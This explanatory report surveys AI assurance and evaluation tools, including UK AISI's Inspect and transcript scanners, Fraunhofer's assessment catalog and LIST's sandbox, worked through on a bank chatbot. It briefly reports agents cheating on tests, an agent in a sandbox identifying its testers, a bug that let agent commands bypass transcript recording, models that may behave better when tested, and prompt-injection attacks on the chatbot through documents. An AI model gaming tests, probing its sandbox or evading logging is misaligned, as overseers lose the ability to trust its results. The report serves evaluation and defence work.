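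The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, although a bad model will produce wide ranges. It also requires no access to the model's internals. *Puncc*, the project's page, states that the guarantee requires exchangeable data, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probabilities.

This assumption fails when conditions change. Suppose the calibration pictures show clear weather and fog doubles every error. The range still extends 40 metres either way, but it now covers only cases where the clear-weather error would have been under 20 metres. If 65% of errors were that small, coverage falls from 90% to about 65%, and the software's output does not show the change. DEEL's documentation lists an optional function for weighting the calibration cases. Engineers who know that fog will be more common in use can give foggy pictures more weight,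 but only if the calibration set includes some.

Even if conditions don't change, the 90% is an average across landings. If nine landings in ten happen by day, the ranges could cover 95% of day landings and only 45% of night landings and still meet the target. Coverage also depends on which pictures happen to be in the calibration set. With 99 of them, the real coverage is typically within about three percentage points of 90%.

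Small error targets require a lot of data. With 99 calibration scores, the lowest target is 1%, because anything lower would require a 100th score. A target of one in a billion would require about a billion calibration cases, so the method does not avoid the testing problem that aircraft certifiers face.

Of the three libraries, Puncc comes closest to AI assurance in the strict sense, because users can test on new data whether its prediction ranges meet a required error target. A regulator could also require that the ranges be no wider than 100 metres, or that they meet the target on night-time data alone.

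### Whether explanations help people

The natural way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. Colin and colleagues, who worked within DEEL, ran this test with 1,150 online participants. The participants studied pictures and the model's answers, and some also saw heatmaps. All of them then predicted the model's answers for new pictures, without heatmaps. The researchers divided the accuracy of people who had seen heatmaps by the accuracy of those who had not, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

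CRAFT's developers later put their own method through the same test. The table compares it with the best of the six attribution methods.

| What participants had to predict | Best attribution method | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, from a model that relied on the background | 1.34 | 1.53 |
| Which of two plant families a leaf belongs to | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| Red fox or kit fox, from a model that often confused them | 1.00 | 0.87 |

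The husky result is strong evidence that explanations can expose a hidden bias. After three rounds of training, people who had seen CRAFT's concepts predicted the model's answers correctly 95.5% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without explanations. But no method helped with the foxes, and understanding a model's failures is one of the main reasons an auditor would want an explanation. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because the two kinds of fox look so alike. A heatmap can highlight an ear without showing which feature of the ear affected the model's answer.

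They also found that heatmaps with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and possibly less useful. This matters because developers often choose between methods by such scores.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could predict a classifier's answers when its explanations were perfectly faithful and when they were partly wrong. They simulated a classifier of time-series charts, so they knew exactly which part of each chart determined its answer. They showed 200 people highlights that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. With perfect highlights, participants predicted the classifier correctly 69% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Of the 51 people who saw perfect highlights, 23 scored at least 80%, while many of the others did little better than chance. At 70% correct, average accuracy fell to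 54%.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 70% correct highlights, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. An auditor's belief that they understand a model is therefore weak evidence that they do.

### Language models and the developers' replies

User studies are expensive, so the Toulouse team tried replacing the people with language models. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model explanations of another model and asked it to predict that model's answers. They ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. The kind of factorisation that CRAFT uses performed best overall, and Interpreto now includes ConSim as its measure of how useful concepts are.

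The next year, in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), the team reported that the stand-in models could score well on the measure without using the explanations. On several datasets, these models predicted over 70% of the answers from the class names alone, mostly by doing the classification task themselves. One version of ConSim prevents this by replacing names such as "surgeon" with "Class 1". The researchers then tried a fake explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which number. It beat every real method, even though it contained no information about how the model worked.

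The team recommends that future tests include a fake explanation of this kind, use several stand-in models, and cover more cases where the model makes mistakes. The team published these findings about its own metric, which is a point in favour of public research. The findings also mean that a ConSim score is not yet good evidence that an explanation is useful.

Sparse autoencoders, which Interpreto also offers, have had similar problems. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a model's activations as a mix of a few features from a very large dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared normal autoencoders with versions whose important parts were kept at or near random values. The partly random versions scored about as well as the normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features were and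 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. On artificial data with known features, three of four designs found only 7–9% of the features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. The usual scores therefore can't show that features from real models are meaningful, though these results don't prove that they are meaningless.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether attributions for 116 such features matched what happened when researchers changed the features directly. SHAP and integrated gradients, both available in Interpreto, had some success predicting the size of the effect, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28, but were close to useless at predicting its direction. A bank's auditor could use them to learn that a feature matters to a loan decision, but not whether it makes approval more or less likely.

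Interpreto's developers ask users to treat explanations as "diagnostic evidence rather than ground truth" and to confirm them with other tests. For example, if a heatmap suggests that the husky model relies on snow, an engineer can photograph huskies on grass and count the errors. The count can serve as assurance evidence, while the heatmap helps the engineer choose what to test. A heatmap that looks sensible doesn't prove that the model has no hidden bias.

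### What still works on closed models

Most of these methods need gradients or activations, which frontier labs do not provide to the public. The table shows what an outside tester can still do without them.

| Method | What the tester needs | Usable on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP | Changed inputs and the resulting scores | Yes, if the service returns scores; otherwise by comparing answers |
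| Deletion test | Changed inputs and the resulting scores | Same as above |
| Integrated gradients and other gradient methods | Gradients | No |
| CRAFT and Interpreto's concepts | Activations, and the ability to run or differentiate the second half of the model | No |
| Split conformal prediction | Predictions, and true answers for a calibration set | Yes, for tasks with checkable answers |

Some methods work without access to a model's internals, but the libraries do not always provide them in a usable form. Interpreto expects a model the user has loaded, so a tester with only paid API access to a chatbot would have to rewrite occlusion for that service. The service may also return only text, without probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) works without probabilities by removing sentences from the input and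 using a second model to check whether the new answer still supports the original one. Removing sentences has a limited effect, because a language model can often produce a plausible answer from what it learned in training.

This kind of test is still useful for the bank's chatbot. If the chatbot reveals a customer's balance, the tester can remove instructions or documents one at a time until the leak stops. A tester who suspects that a model behaves better when tested can remove the phrases that make a conversation look artificial and see whether the answers get worse. Such experiments can show which parts of the input affect the answers, but not what happens inside the model. Conformal prediction also works on a closed chatbot, but the tester must recalibrate whenever the developer updates the model.

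Frontier labs can apply white-box methods to their own models. Korznikov and colleagues note that researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Neither lab has published its model's size, but both models are almost certainly far larger than the biggest one in Interpreto's demonstrations, which has 8 billion parameters. The labs have since replaced both models.

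The Toulouse work is easier to check because anyone can download Interpreto and an open-weight model and repeat the demonstration on news articles, which takes under three minutes on a gaming graphics card. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an experiment on the internals of Claude 3 Sonnet without the company's permission. UK AISI can also work on open-weight models, but it needs a lab's agreement to examine the activations of a closed one.

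## Evaluation software from government AI safety and security institutes

Inspect, which UK AISI released in May 2024, is the best-known tool from the government institutes. It gives a model tasks and grades the output, so it needs only black-box access, unlike most of the Toulouse explanation methods. A university group can run the same test on a closed model from OpenAI and on an open-weight model that it hosts itself.

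The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) presents Inspect as the first AI safety testing platform from a state-backed body to be released for wider use. That is debatable, because NIST put an early version of its own test platform, Dioptra, online in 2022. Inspect has an MIT licence, according to Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), so anyone may use, change or sell the code if they keep the copyright notice.

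### One agent test from start to finish

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It runs a command, reads the output and picks the next command. AISI's *Tutorial* shows how to test one on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must find a short string of text, the flag, hidden on a Linux machine.

The test starts with a dataset, which is typically a table with an input column and a target column, according to AISI's *Inspect*. Here the input is the text of the challenge, plus some files that Inspect copies onto the machine, and the target is the correct flag.

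Inspect passes the input to a solver, the part of the test that produces an answer. The simplest solver calls the model once. The flag exercise uses a ready-made agent with two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python. The agent lets the model reason, call a tool, read the result and repeat. In a typical run, the model might list the files, identify an unusually large photograph, search it for text and decode the string it finds.

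These commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the tester's computer from careless or hostile commands. The tutorial uses a Docker container, and OECD's *Inspect* lists Kubernetes and Proxmox among the alternatives. Isolation can be incomplete, though. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of the human operators.

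The tester also sets limits, in this case 30 messages and three submissions. An agent that would have found the flag on its fortieth message scores zero, the same as one that would never have found it. UK AISI has found that tests with modest computing limits understate what models can do on cyber tasks. AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* therefore recommends that test writers first let a capable model try each task to see how many turns it needs.

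When the agent submits an answer, the scorer checks whether it contains the flag. Answers that can take many forms, such as advice on storing passwords, are harder to grade. For these, Inspect can use a language model to grade whether the answer matches the target. The default grader is the model under test, which is convenient while writing a test but a poor choice for a published result. The tester can choose a different model.

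Inspect writes the whole run to a log, including the messages, the commands and their output, the settings and the score. A tester can open the log in a browser and see where the agent went wrong. If the scorer has a bug, the tester can fix it and grade the log again without paying for another run.

### The shared collection of tests

UK AISI also maintains Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests. It launched the collection in November 2024 with a few dozen tests, and by June 2026 there were more than 200, covering coding, reasoning, general knowledge and agent tasks. Each test runs on any model that Inspect supports.

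Inspect Evals saves work and removes a common source of disagreement by letting groups start from the same code. A research paper usually includes its questions but leaves some details open, such as how to word the instructions or what to do when a model writes "The answer is probably B". Two groups that fill in those details differently can report different scores for the same model.

Different groups can still get different results on the same test, because the collection's rules ask contributors to let users replace the dataset, the solver, the scorer and the grading model. A report that names only the test omits much of what another group would need to repeat the evaluation. Developers may also train models on public tests, either deliberately or because the questions are widely available online, so a high score may come partly from memorization.

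### What a score of 62% is worth

Suppose a model attempts 200 unrelated tasks and solves 124, a score of 62%. The tester could have written a different 200 tasks of the same kind, and the score would have come out a little different. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.62 × 0.38/200) ≈ 0.034,

or about 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 55% to 69%. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends a different formula, the Wilson interval, which works better in small tests and never leaves the range from 0% to 100%. It makes almost no difference here. For a model that solved 2 tasks out of 20, the simple formula gives a lower limit below zero, while the Wilson interval runs from about 3% to 30%.

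Suppose a second model solves 136 of 200 tasks, or 68%. Its standard error is 3.3 points, and if the two scores are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of √(3.4² + 3.3²), or about 4.8 points. Two equally good models would show a gap of six points or more about one time in five. The second model may well be better, but this result is weak evidence of that.

The tester can often make the comparison more precise without writing more tasks. If both models attempted the same 200 tasks, those that both solved or both failed don't help show which model is stronger. If the rival solved 18 tasks that the first model failed, and the first model solved 6 that the rival failed, the gap is still six points, but its standard error falls to about 2.4 points and the rival's lead now looks real. If the models had disagreed on 92 tasks instead of 24, with the same six-point gap, the comparison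 would be about as uncertain as before. The tester needs the logs to tell these cases apart, because the published percentages could be the same in both.

All of this assumes unrelated tasks. Test writers often produce families of them, such as five questions about the same piece of software, and a model that doesn't understand the software may fail all five. Inspect can calculate a clustered standard error, which first adds up the deviations from the average within each family:

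SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σ *d*ₖ²), where *d*ₖ = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*) over the tasks in family *k*.

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and *x̄* is the overall score. When tasks in the same family tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations from *x̄* add up before they are squared, which increases the standard error. If the 200 tasks were 40 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same family, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The standard error would rise from 3.4 to 5.9 points, the same as for a test with about 67 unrelated tasks.

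Running each task several times reduces the effect of chance on each result, but it doesn't add new tasks. The tester must also decide how to combine the attempts. A model that succeeds 60% of the time on a task has a 99% chance of at least one success in five tries and an 8% chance of five successes. Inspect can report either figure. The first is more relevant to a hacking test, since an attacker may need only one success, while the second is more relevant to a company that wants an agent to pay invoices.

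UK AISI has also released HiBayES (2025), which fits statistical models to results that fall into groups, and optstop (2026). Optstop stops repeating a task once its estimate is precise or stable enough, which leaves more computing for tasks whose estimates are still uncertain.

### Why evaluators began to analyse transcripts

A pass rate shows how often an agent failed, but not why. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 transcripts, the readable records of what agents did and saw, from agents based on nine models attempting 71 capture-the-flag tasks. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Two agents called a tool on fewer than half their turns, although their instructions required one every turn.

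Refusals can make an agent's score understate its capability. An agent that refuses 10% of its attempts and solves 54% of the total has solved 60% of the attempts it did not refuse. Someone who bypassed the refusals would have access to that higher capability.

Many of these transcripts were as long as a novel, and agent runs have grown longer since. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to research a machine-learning problem and write a paper about it. The main agent made 554 tool calls and delegated work to other agents 79 times. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the delegated work. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 650 hours to read it all, or nearly four months of full-time work. Runs of this length are also expensive, so an institute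 can afford only a few, and a few final scores provide little information on their own.

Inspect Scout automates much of the work of reading transcripts. UK AISI built it with Meridian Labs, the organisation founded by JJ Allaire, who created Inspect. A user writes a scanner, a small program that looks for one thing in each transcript. The scanner can search for a fixed pattern or ask a language model a question, such as whether the agent refused to help. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends reading some transcripts by hand before designing a scanner, then checking the scanner's results against human judgements.

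That check matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and a scanner catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 95 transcripts that contain cheating and 198 that don't, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. An evaluator who published the raw count of 293 would report almost three times as much cheating as there was.

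CAISI had the same shortage of people to read transcripts. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the review system it built on Inspect, in which several language models score each transcript. Each model receives a list of the known ways to cheat on that test, with examples, and information about the intended solution. It then rates from 1 to 10 how confident it is that the transcript shows cheating, and CAISI counted cases that averaged at least 5. CAISI later helped the Scout developers choose features and contributed to a joint paper on method, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

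Transect, which UK AISI released in October 2026, builds on Scout and reconstructs the course of a single long run. The user first describes the type of test and the activities to look for, such as forming hypotheses or running experiments. Some scanners then extract plain facts, such as the number of tokens used on each turn, and others use language models to label what the agent was doing. The report shows both on one timeline, and a reviewer can click a label to reach the passage it came from.

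The timeline for the machine-learning paper showed a lot of operational work and manuscript writing but little sustained effort to come up with hypotheses. A grader who read only the finished manuscript could easily have missed that.

Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that analysts choose the judging model, the categories and the unit of text to label, and that a series of defensible choices can produce a finding nobody else can reproduce. Transect records these choices and can measure how often the judges agree. But three models may agree because they make the same mistake, so someone still has to compare a sample of the labels with an expert's reading. Such experts are hard to find for a test of AI research skill.

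### The Engineering Playbook

An organisation that downloads Inspect still has to build a good deal around it. UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook in June 2026 to describe that surrounding infrastructure, with links to code where the institute has released any. The guide has five parts:

- Evaluate covers Inspect itself and the design of repeatable tests.
- Isolate deals with matching the strength of the sandbox to the danger of the task.
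- Connect describes a layer between researchers and the companies whose models they call, which keeps an audit record and controls spending.
- Run covers the researcher's working environment, including data and computing.
- Scale explains how to host the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

A new institute in a small country could copy this design and avoid some expensive mistakes, but it would still need engineers to run the system and a supercomputer for the last part. AISI presented the Playbook at a July 2026 meeting of the international network of government institutes in Seoul, according to its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network, which includes institutes from Kenya, Singapore and Japan, had just finished its first joint guidance on good practice.

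### Who uses Inspect

The most convincing evidence comes from organisations that already had an alternative. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had run tens of thousands of samples on its own software before it tried Inspect for three months. It then announced in *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) that it would retire that software and build all new tests on Inspect. Converting tests for partners who used other systems had been painful, and Apollo saw little sense in each group separately solving problems such as secure sandboxing.

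METR, an evaluator known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, has built a cloud platform on Inspect. A METR staff member calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations, and METR's *running scans* shows that the platform also uses Scout. CAISI confirmed in December 2025 that it runs its evaluations on Inspect. UK AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect but does not name them.

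There is less evidence of Inspect's use at frontier labs. Hamel.dev's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, a summary of a talk by Allaire, reports that major labs including Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted it widely. Allaire is well placed to know this but has a reason to emphasise it, and it is unclear from the summary whether the labs use Inspect for a few experiments or for decisions about releasing a model.

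More than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's main package by June 2026. That count doesn't separate outside contributors from paid maintainers, and some may have only fixed a spelling mistake, but it does show that a fair number of people know the code well enough to change it. The OECD's catalogue of AI tools lists no use cases for Inspect, so a lack of use cases there is weak evidence that a tool is unused.

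### Dioptra and Project Moonshot

Two other public bodies offer open test software for different purposes. NIST designed Dioptra to measure how attacks and defences affect a machine-learning model. For example, a tester could put digital stickers on pictures of road signs, count how many signs the model misreads, then add a defence and count again. Dioptra records each combination. When NIST announced the full version in July 2024, the software worked without modification only on models that users could download, which excluded most frontier models.

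Project Moonshot came out in May 2024, a few weeks after Inspect. The AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up to promote AI testing, intended it for companies that build applications on language models. A bank, for example, can connect its chatbot, choose a "cookbook" of tests on a subject such as bias, and read the grades on a web page. Staff can also use it for red-teaming, or trying to provoke harmful or mistaken answers.

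| | Inspect | Dioptra | Project Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Testing the abilities and behaviour of language models and agents | Measuring the effects of attacks and defences on models | Benchmarking and red-teaming language-model applications |
| Licence | MIT | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, for the parts under NIST copyright | Apache 2.0 |
| Who maintains it | UK AISI with Meridian Labs | NIST staff and contractors | AI Verify Foundation |
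| Best suited to | Evaluators who can program | Security researchers with their own models | Companies testing a product |

All three licences allow commercial use, so the differences between them matter little in practice. There is much less public evidence of outside use for Dioptra and Moonshot than for Inspect. Even CAISI, which belongs to the agency that wrote Dioptra, chose the British-made Inspect for its evaluations. That choice made sense for testing agents, but it is no reason for a laboratory that studies attacks on image classifiers to avoid Dioptra. A bank with no programmers to spare would probably find Moonshot more useful than either.

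Inspect's maintenance is easier to judge because AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists every release, including 11 between 6 and 31 October 2026. Several added support for new models, such as Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5. An evaluation tool that went a few months without such updates would be unable to test the models people ask about.

### When everybody uses the same tool

A shared tool makes results easier to compare. If the British and American institutes run the same test on a model and get different scores, they can rule out differences in test version and settings and look for more informative explanations. They can also exchange logs, which helps in joint work such as their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, published in July 2026.

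The drawback of shared software is that every user also gets the same bugs. Until 6 October 2026, two of Inspect's scorers gave full marks whenever the correct answer became blank after the software stripped out things like punctuation. This would affect few questions in most tests, but it would affect them for every user, so two institutes getting the same result would not have ruled out the error. Another fix, on 28 October, stopped agents' commands from bypassing transcript recording. That bug is more worrying because evaluators rely on the transcript to find out about everything else.

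Defaults that aren't bugs can spread in the same way. AISI's *Scoring Policy* explains that Inspect leaves a task out of the score if it crashes and the run continues. If 20 of the 76 failures had been crashes for the model that solved 124 of 200 tasks, Inspect would divide 124 by 180 and report 69%, slightly above the rival's 68%. Leaving out crashes is right if the tester's server broke down, but it inflates the model's score if the model's own commands used up the memory. The log shows how many tasks went unscored, but a reader who sees only the headline percentage has no reason to check it.

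Open code partly remedies this, because any user can find such an error and propose a correction, and evaluators who kept their logs can then grade them again. Frequent releases can also affect scores. An update on 9 October changed the order in which some tests present text and images, and its release notes included a warning that scores might shift. Evaluators should therefore publish the version they used. If a government might act on a result, it would also be worth repeating at least part of the test with software that shares no code with Inspect, though few institutes have staff to spare for that.

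### What UK AISI keeps closed

UK AISI says the Playbook opens "parts of the research stack", and some of the rest will probably stay closed. The 71 capture-the-flag tasks in its transcript study come from a private collection. Publishing such tasks would let developers train on them, which would make the scores meaningless, and tests about biological or chemical weapons could contain dangerous information.

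An institute can also keep the agent around the model private. Inspect comes with a basic agent, but an evaluator can write one with better instructions and more tools, which can raise the model's score considerably. An institute trying to find the upper limit of a model's hacking ability has to build such agents, and has good reason not to publish them, because hackers could use them.

Outsiders can therefore check much of the software behind a UK AISI cyber evaluation, including the code that computes the standard error, but they cannot repeat the evaluation. They could test the same model on public tasks with Inspect's basic agent. If its score were lower, they would not know whether the private tasks were easier or the institute's agent was better. Another government institute could find out which if UK AISI shared its tasks and agent in confidence and both institutes had access to the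 model.

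## Testing deployed AI systems at Fraunhofer, LNE and LIST

A bank that wants to put a chatbot on its website needs to know whether the chatbot will quote the right overdraft fee and keep one customer's balance hidden from another. The bank can't learn either from Inspect results for the underlying model, so somebody has to test the whole system. Three applied institutes do this kind of work: Fraunhofer IAIS, an AI and data analysis institute near Bonn; LNE, the French measurement laboratory; and the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST).

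### The AI Assessment Catalog, step by step

Fraunhofer IAIS published its AI Assessment Catalog in German in July 2021 and later in English, as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023). Developers can follow it when building an application, and assessors when examining one. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that quality criteria depend heavily on context, since software that sorts job applications can do different harm from software that inspects car bodies. The catalog therefore provides a procedure, and users set the specific requirements themselves.

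The assessor starts with a profile of the application that describes what it does, where people will use it and what it consists of. This chatbot answers questions about fees, tells logged-in customers their balances and passes complaints to staff. It consists of a language model rented from a frontier lab, a search tool that finds the relevant bank documents, a connection to the account database and a filter on outgoing messages. The assessor will judge all of these together.

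Next comes the protection requirements analysis. The assessor estimates how much harm a failure could do in each of six dimensions of trustworthiness.

| Dimension | What could go wrong at the bank | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Customers who write in broken German get worse answers | Medium |
| Autonomy and control | A customer with an urgent problem cannot reach a human | Medium |
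| Transparency | Customers believe they are writing to a member of staff | Low |
| Reliability | The chatbot quotes the wrong overdraft fee | Medium |
| Safety and security | An attacker takes control of the chatbot through a document it reads | High |
| Data protection | The chatbot reveals another customer's balance | High |

The assessor then divides the dimensions into risk areas. Reliability has separate areas for ordinary cases, robustness, catching errors and estimating uncertainty. In each area, the assessor analyses the risks, sets an objective and chooses criteria that show whether the application meets it. If the objective is that customers get correct information about fees, the criterion might be that the chatbot correctly answers at least 92% of questions like those in the bank's old correspondence. For leaks, the criterion might be that testers fail in all 3,000 attempts to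 extract someone else's balance. By the 3/*n* rule, that result would support the claim that similar attacks succeed less than once in a thousand attempts.

The bank must then show what it has done to meet the objectives. The catalog groups these measures by whether they apply to the data, the AI component, the system that contains it, or operation. To prevent leaks, the bank could remove real customer records from the examples it uses to tune the model, and train the model to refuse questions about other people. It could also restrict the database so that it returns only the account of the person who has logged in, and alert staff when an outgoing message contains somebody else's account number. The database restriction is the best of these because it works even if an attacker tricks the model, but testing the model alone would not reveal it.

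In the overall assessment, the assessor uses the measures and test results to support a conclusion about the remaining risk. For leaks, the argument might be that the chatbot can reach only one account at a time, that 3,000 attacks failed, and that staff can switch the chatbot off within minutes. The main remaining risk would then be a bug in the database restriction, which the bank already accepts for its mobile app. A regulator who disagrees can point to the step that fails, which is harder if the assessment gives only a score.

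The last step is to weigh the dimensions against each other. If the bank keeps every conversation for a year, its staff can find more wrong answers, but a thief can also steal more personal data. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues say in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) that the purpose of the application should decide such trade-offs.

A procedure like this lets the bank set its own pass marks, so it could accept 85% correct answers instead of 92%. The assessor's independence matters too. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* lists building safeguards into a client's system alongside testing systems and writing a scientific report on them. If one client bought both services for the same chatbot, the institute would be checking its own work.

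A shared minimum standard would leave less up to the client. Fraunhofer IAIS is developing a voluntary one in the MISSION KI project, with partners including PwC Germany and the testing company TÜV AI.Lab. The standard covers low-risk AI systems, so it would be of limited help with a chatbot that can open customers' accounts.

### Applications built on a foundation model

The catalog came out more than a year before ChatGPT, when companies usually trained a model for one task. Foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, are harder to test. Carmakers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle must work, such as motorways in daylight. Testers can divide that domain into parts and search each for weak points, such as tunnels or low sun.

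Mock and colleagues consider it practically impossible to write such a description for a foundation model because its possible inputs are too varied. Developers therefore compare foundation models on benchmarks, which rank them on types of task but do not test for the weak points of a particular product.

They solve this by keeping the requirements and tests at the level of the application. They compare this with a software team that lets a model write some of its code. The team has no reason to drop its tests, because passing them justifies confidence in the code whoever wrote it. The comparison works well for questions about overdraft fees, most of which the bank can list. It works less well for leaks, because attackers will look for wordings the testers did not think of.

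The adapted method has six steps. The bank defines what the application should do and where, analyses its risks and picks metrics, chooses a foundation model, selects data for development and testing, builds and tests the application, and monitors it in use. Because the bank writes its requirements before it chooses a model, it is less tempted to tailor them to a model it has already bought. Mock and colleagues add that foundation models can generate test data, such as a thousand different ways to ask for a neighbour's balance.

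The best argument for testing applications is that harm depends on how a model is used. The same model might quote a wrong fee at a bank and a wrong dose in a hospital, and its developer cannot test for either error without knowing the bank's price list or the hospital's patients. The EU's AI Act also assigns many systems a risk level based on their purpose. Mock and colleagues make a more practical case for urgency, warning that companies can now build an application so quickly that they may skip quality assurance altogether.

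According to Mock and colleagues, an assessor who tests an application still has to ask whether the foundation model itself is trustworthy. They expect the model's provider to help answer that only under pressure from regulators or the market, because providers have so much market power.

Monitoring, the last of the six steps, depends on suitable tools. In *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape*, Helmer, Stein and colleagues (2025) identified 43 metrics for the trustworthiness of language models and 23 monitoring tools, and found gaps in the tools' coverage of the metrics. A bank therefore can't assume that a monitoring product will measure what its assessor chose. Some metrics are also hard for any tool to calculate. Software can time every reply, but comparing the quality of answers for different groups of customers requires data on who belongs to which group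 and which answers were right. The bank may have neither, and data protection law may limit its right to collect data on group membership.

### What measurement science adds

LNE has carried out at least 1,500 AI evaluations. This work is part of metrology, an older discipline with strict practices for reporting measurements. Three of these practices matter for the bank: using reference data, checking repeatability and stating uncertainty.

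Reference data serve the same purpose as the known weight a technician uses to check a scale. For the chatbot, they could be 1,000 questions about fees, with answers that specialists wrote independently and the chatbot's developers have never seen. The specialists will sometimes disagree, perhaps because the price list is ambiguous, and their disagreements make the reference data slightly uncertain.

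A test is repeatable if the same laboratory gets nearly the same result when it runs the test again under the same conditions. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a single run does not show whether the test is repeatable. The laboratory also has to record the model version, the settings and the bank's documents, or it will not know whether the conditions were the same.

Suppose the chatbot answers 94% of the 1,000 questions correctly. The choice of questions and the randomness of the answers give the score a standard error of 0.75 percentage points. If doubts about the reference answers add an independent uncertainty of 1 point, the combined uncertainty is

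*u* = √(0.75² + 1²) = 1.25 points.

Laboratories usually report about twice this figure, which here gives 94% ± 2.5 points, or 91.5% to 96.5%. The bank required 92%. The score is higher than that, but a cautious laboratory would not report a pass, because the lower end of the range is below 92%.

The calculation also shows that resolving the specialists' disagreements could improve the test more than adding questions. Increasing the number of questions from 1,000 to 4,000, as an engineer who considered only the sampling error would do, would raise the lower end only to 91.9%, still short of the requirement. If the specialists instead resolved enough of their disagreements to halve the uncertainty in the reference, the lower end would rise to 92.2% and the chatbot would pass.

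### LIST's sandbox and the Luxembourgish exams

LIST runs an AI Sandbox, a testing environment where organisations can check models for robustness, bias and regulatory compliance. Its users have included Banque Internationale à Luxembourg, the City of Luxembourg and the French AI developer Mistral, according to the University of Luxembourg's *New open-source tool accelerates testing for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2026).

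Luxembourgish has only a few hundred thousand speakers, so developers in California have little reason to study how well models handle it, but a city that wants a chatbot for residents needs to know. *Tools and Results for Trustworthy AI* describes a LIST test in which researchers gave 54 models the official exams of Luxembourg's national language institute, from level A1 (beginner) to B2 (fairly fluent). Many models coped with the elementary levels, but performance fell sharply at B1 and B2, and only a handful of large models reached the top level.

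The exams are good reference data because language teachers designed them for another purpose and their levels already have a meaning. They are less good at predicting how a model will do at work. A person who passes B2 can probably also read a letter from the housing office, but a model may have learned to answer exam questions without being able to read such letters reliably. The result is still useful for a buyer, because LIST points out that large models are often out of reach for small European companies, and a cheap model that does well in English may be the wrong choice for Luxembourg.

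LIST and the University of Luxembourg have since built the AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator, which lets other organisations set up their own testing environment. They presented it in October 2025, and the Luxembourg AI Factory, a national support programme for companies that adopt AI, released it as open source on 10 June 2026. The configurator is meant for companies that assess their own systems and for authorities that run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision.

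A user picks tests, datasets and controls from a catalogue. Controls are specific safeguards that somebody can check. The bank might start from the requirement that customers never see each other's data, select a control on account access, and attach a test that tries to get around it. The software then generates a testing environment with a dashboard, a report generator and tamper-proof records for auditors. The bank can run all of this on its own servers, so customer data does not have to leave the bank.

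The University of Luxembourg describes the work the tool replaces as slow, costly and largely manual. Several European pilots are under way. Tamper-proof records can show an auditor that nobody altered a result, but the bank could still have picked easy tests.

### Testing facilities for European cities

The EU and national governments also pay jointly for testing and experimentation facilities. These are networks of sites where companies can try nearly finished AI products in realistic conditions before selling them. Separate networks serve manufacturing, healthcare, farming and cities. The one for cities is Citcom.ai, whose *AI Assessment Catalogue* has no connection with Fraunhofer's catalog despite the name. It lists four tools, all from LIST:

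- FAIRGAME uses language models to play users with different identities, personalities and requests, so that a city can test its chatbot in realistic conversations before launch.
- MLA-BiTe lets staff without technical training write local scenarios that may expose discrimination, in several languages.
- MLA-Reject generates difficult prompts to check whether an assistant refuses unsafe requests.
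- Legal KG-RAG reorganises a collection of laws as a network of linked facts, so that a city can compare this with ordinary document search.

A city might use FAIRGAME to simulate two residents who ask its chatbot the same question about housing benefit, one in fluent French and one in halting French, and compare the advice they get. This is much cheaper than recruiting volunteers. But a language model playing a confused pensioner may not write like a real one, so the city should still test the chatbot with some real residents.

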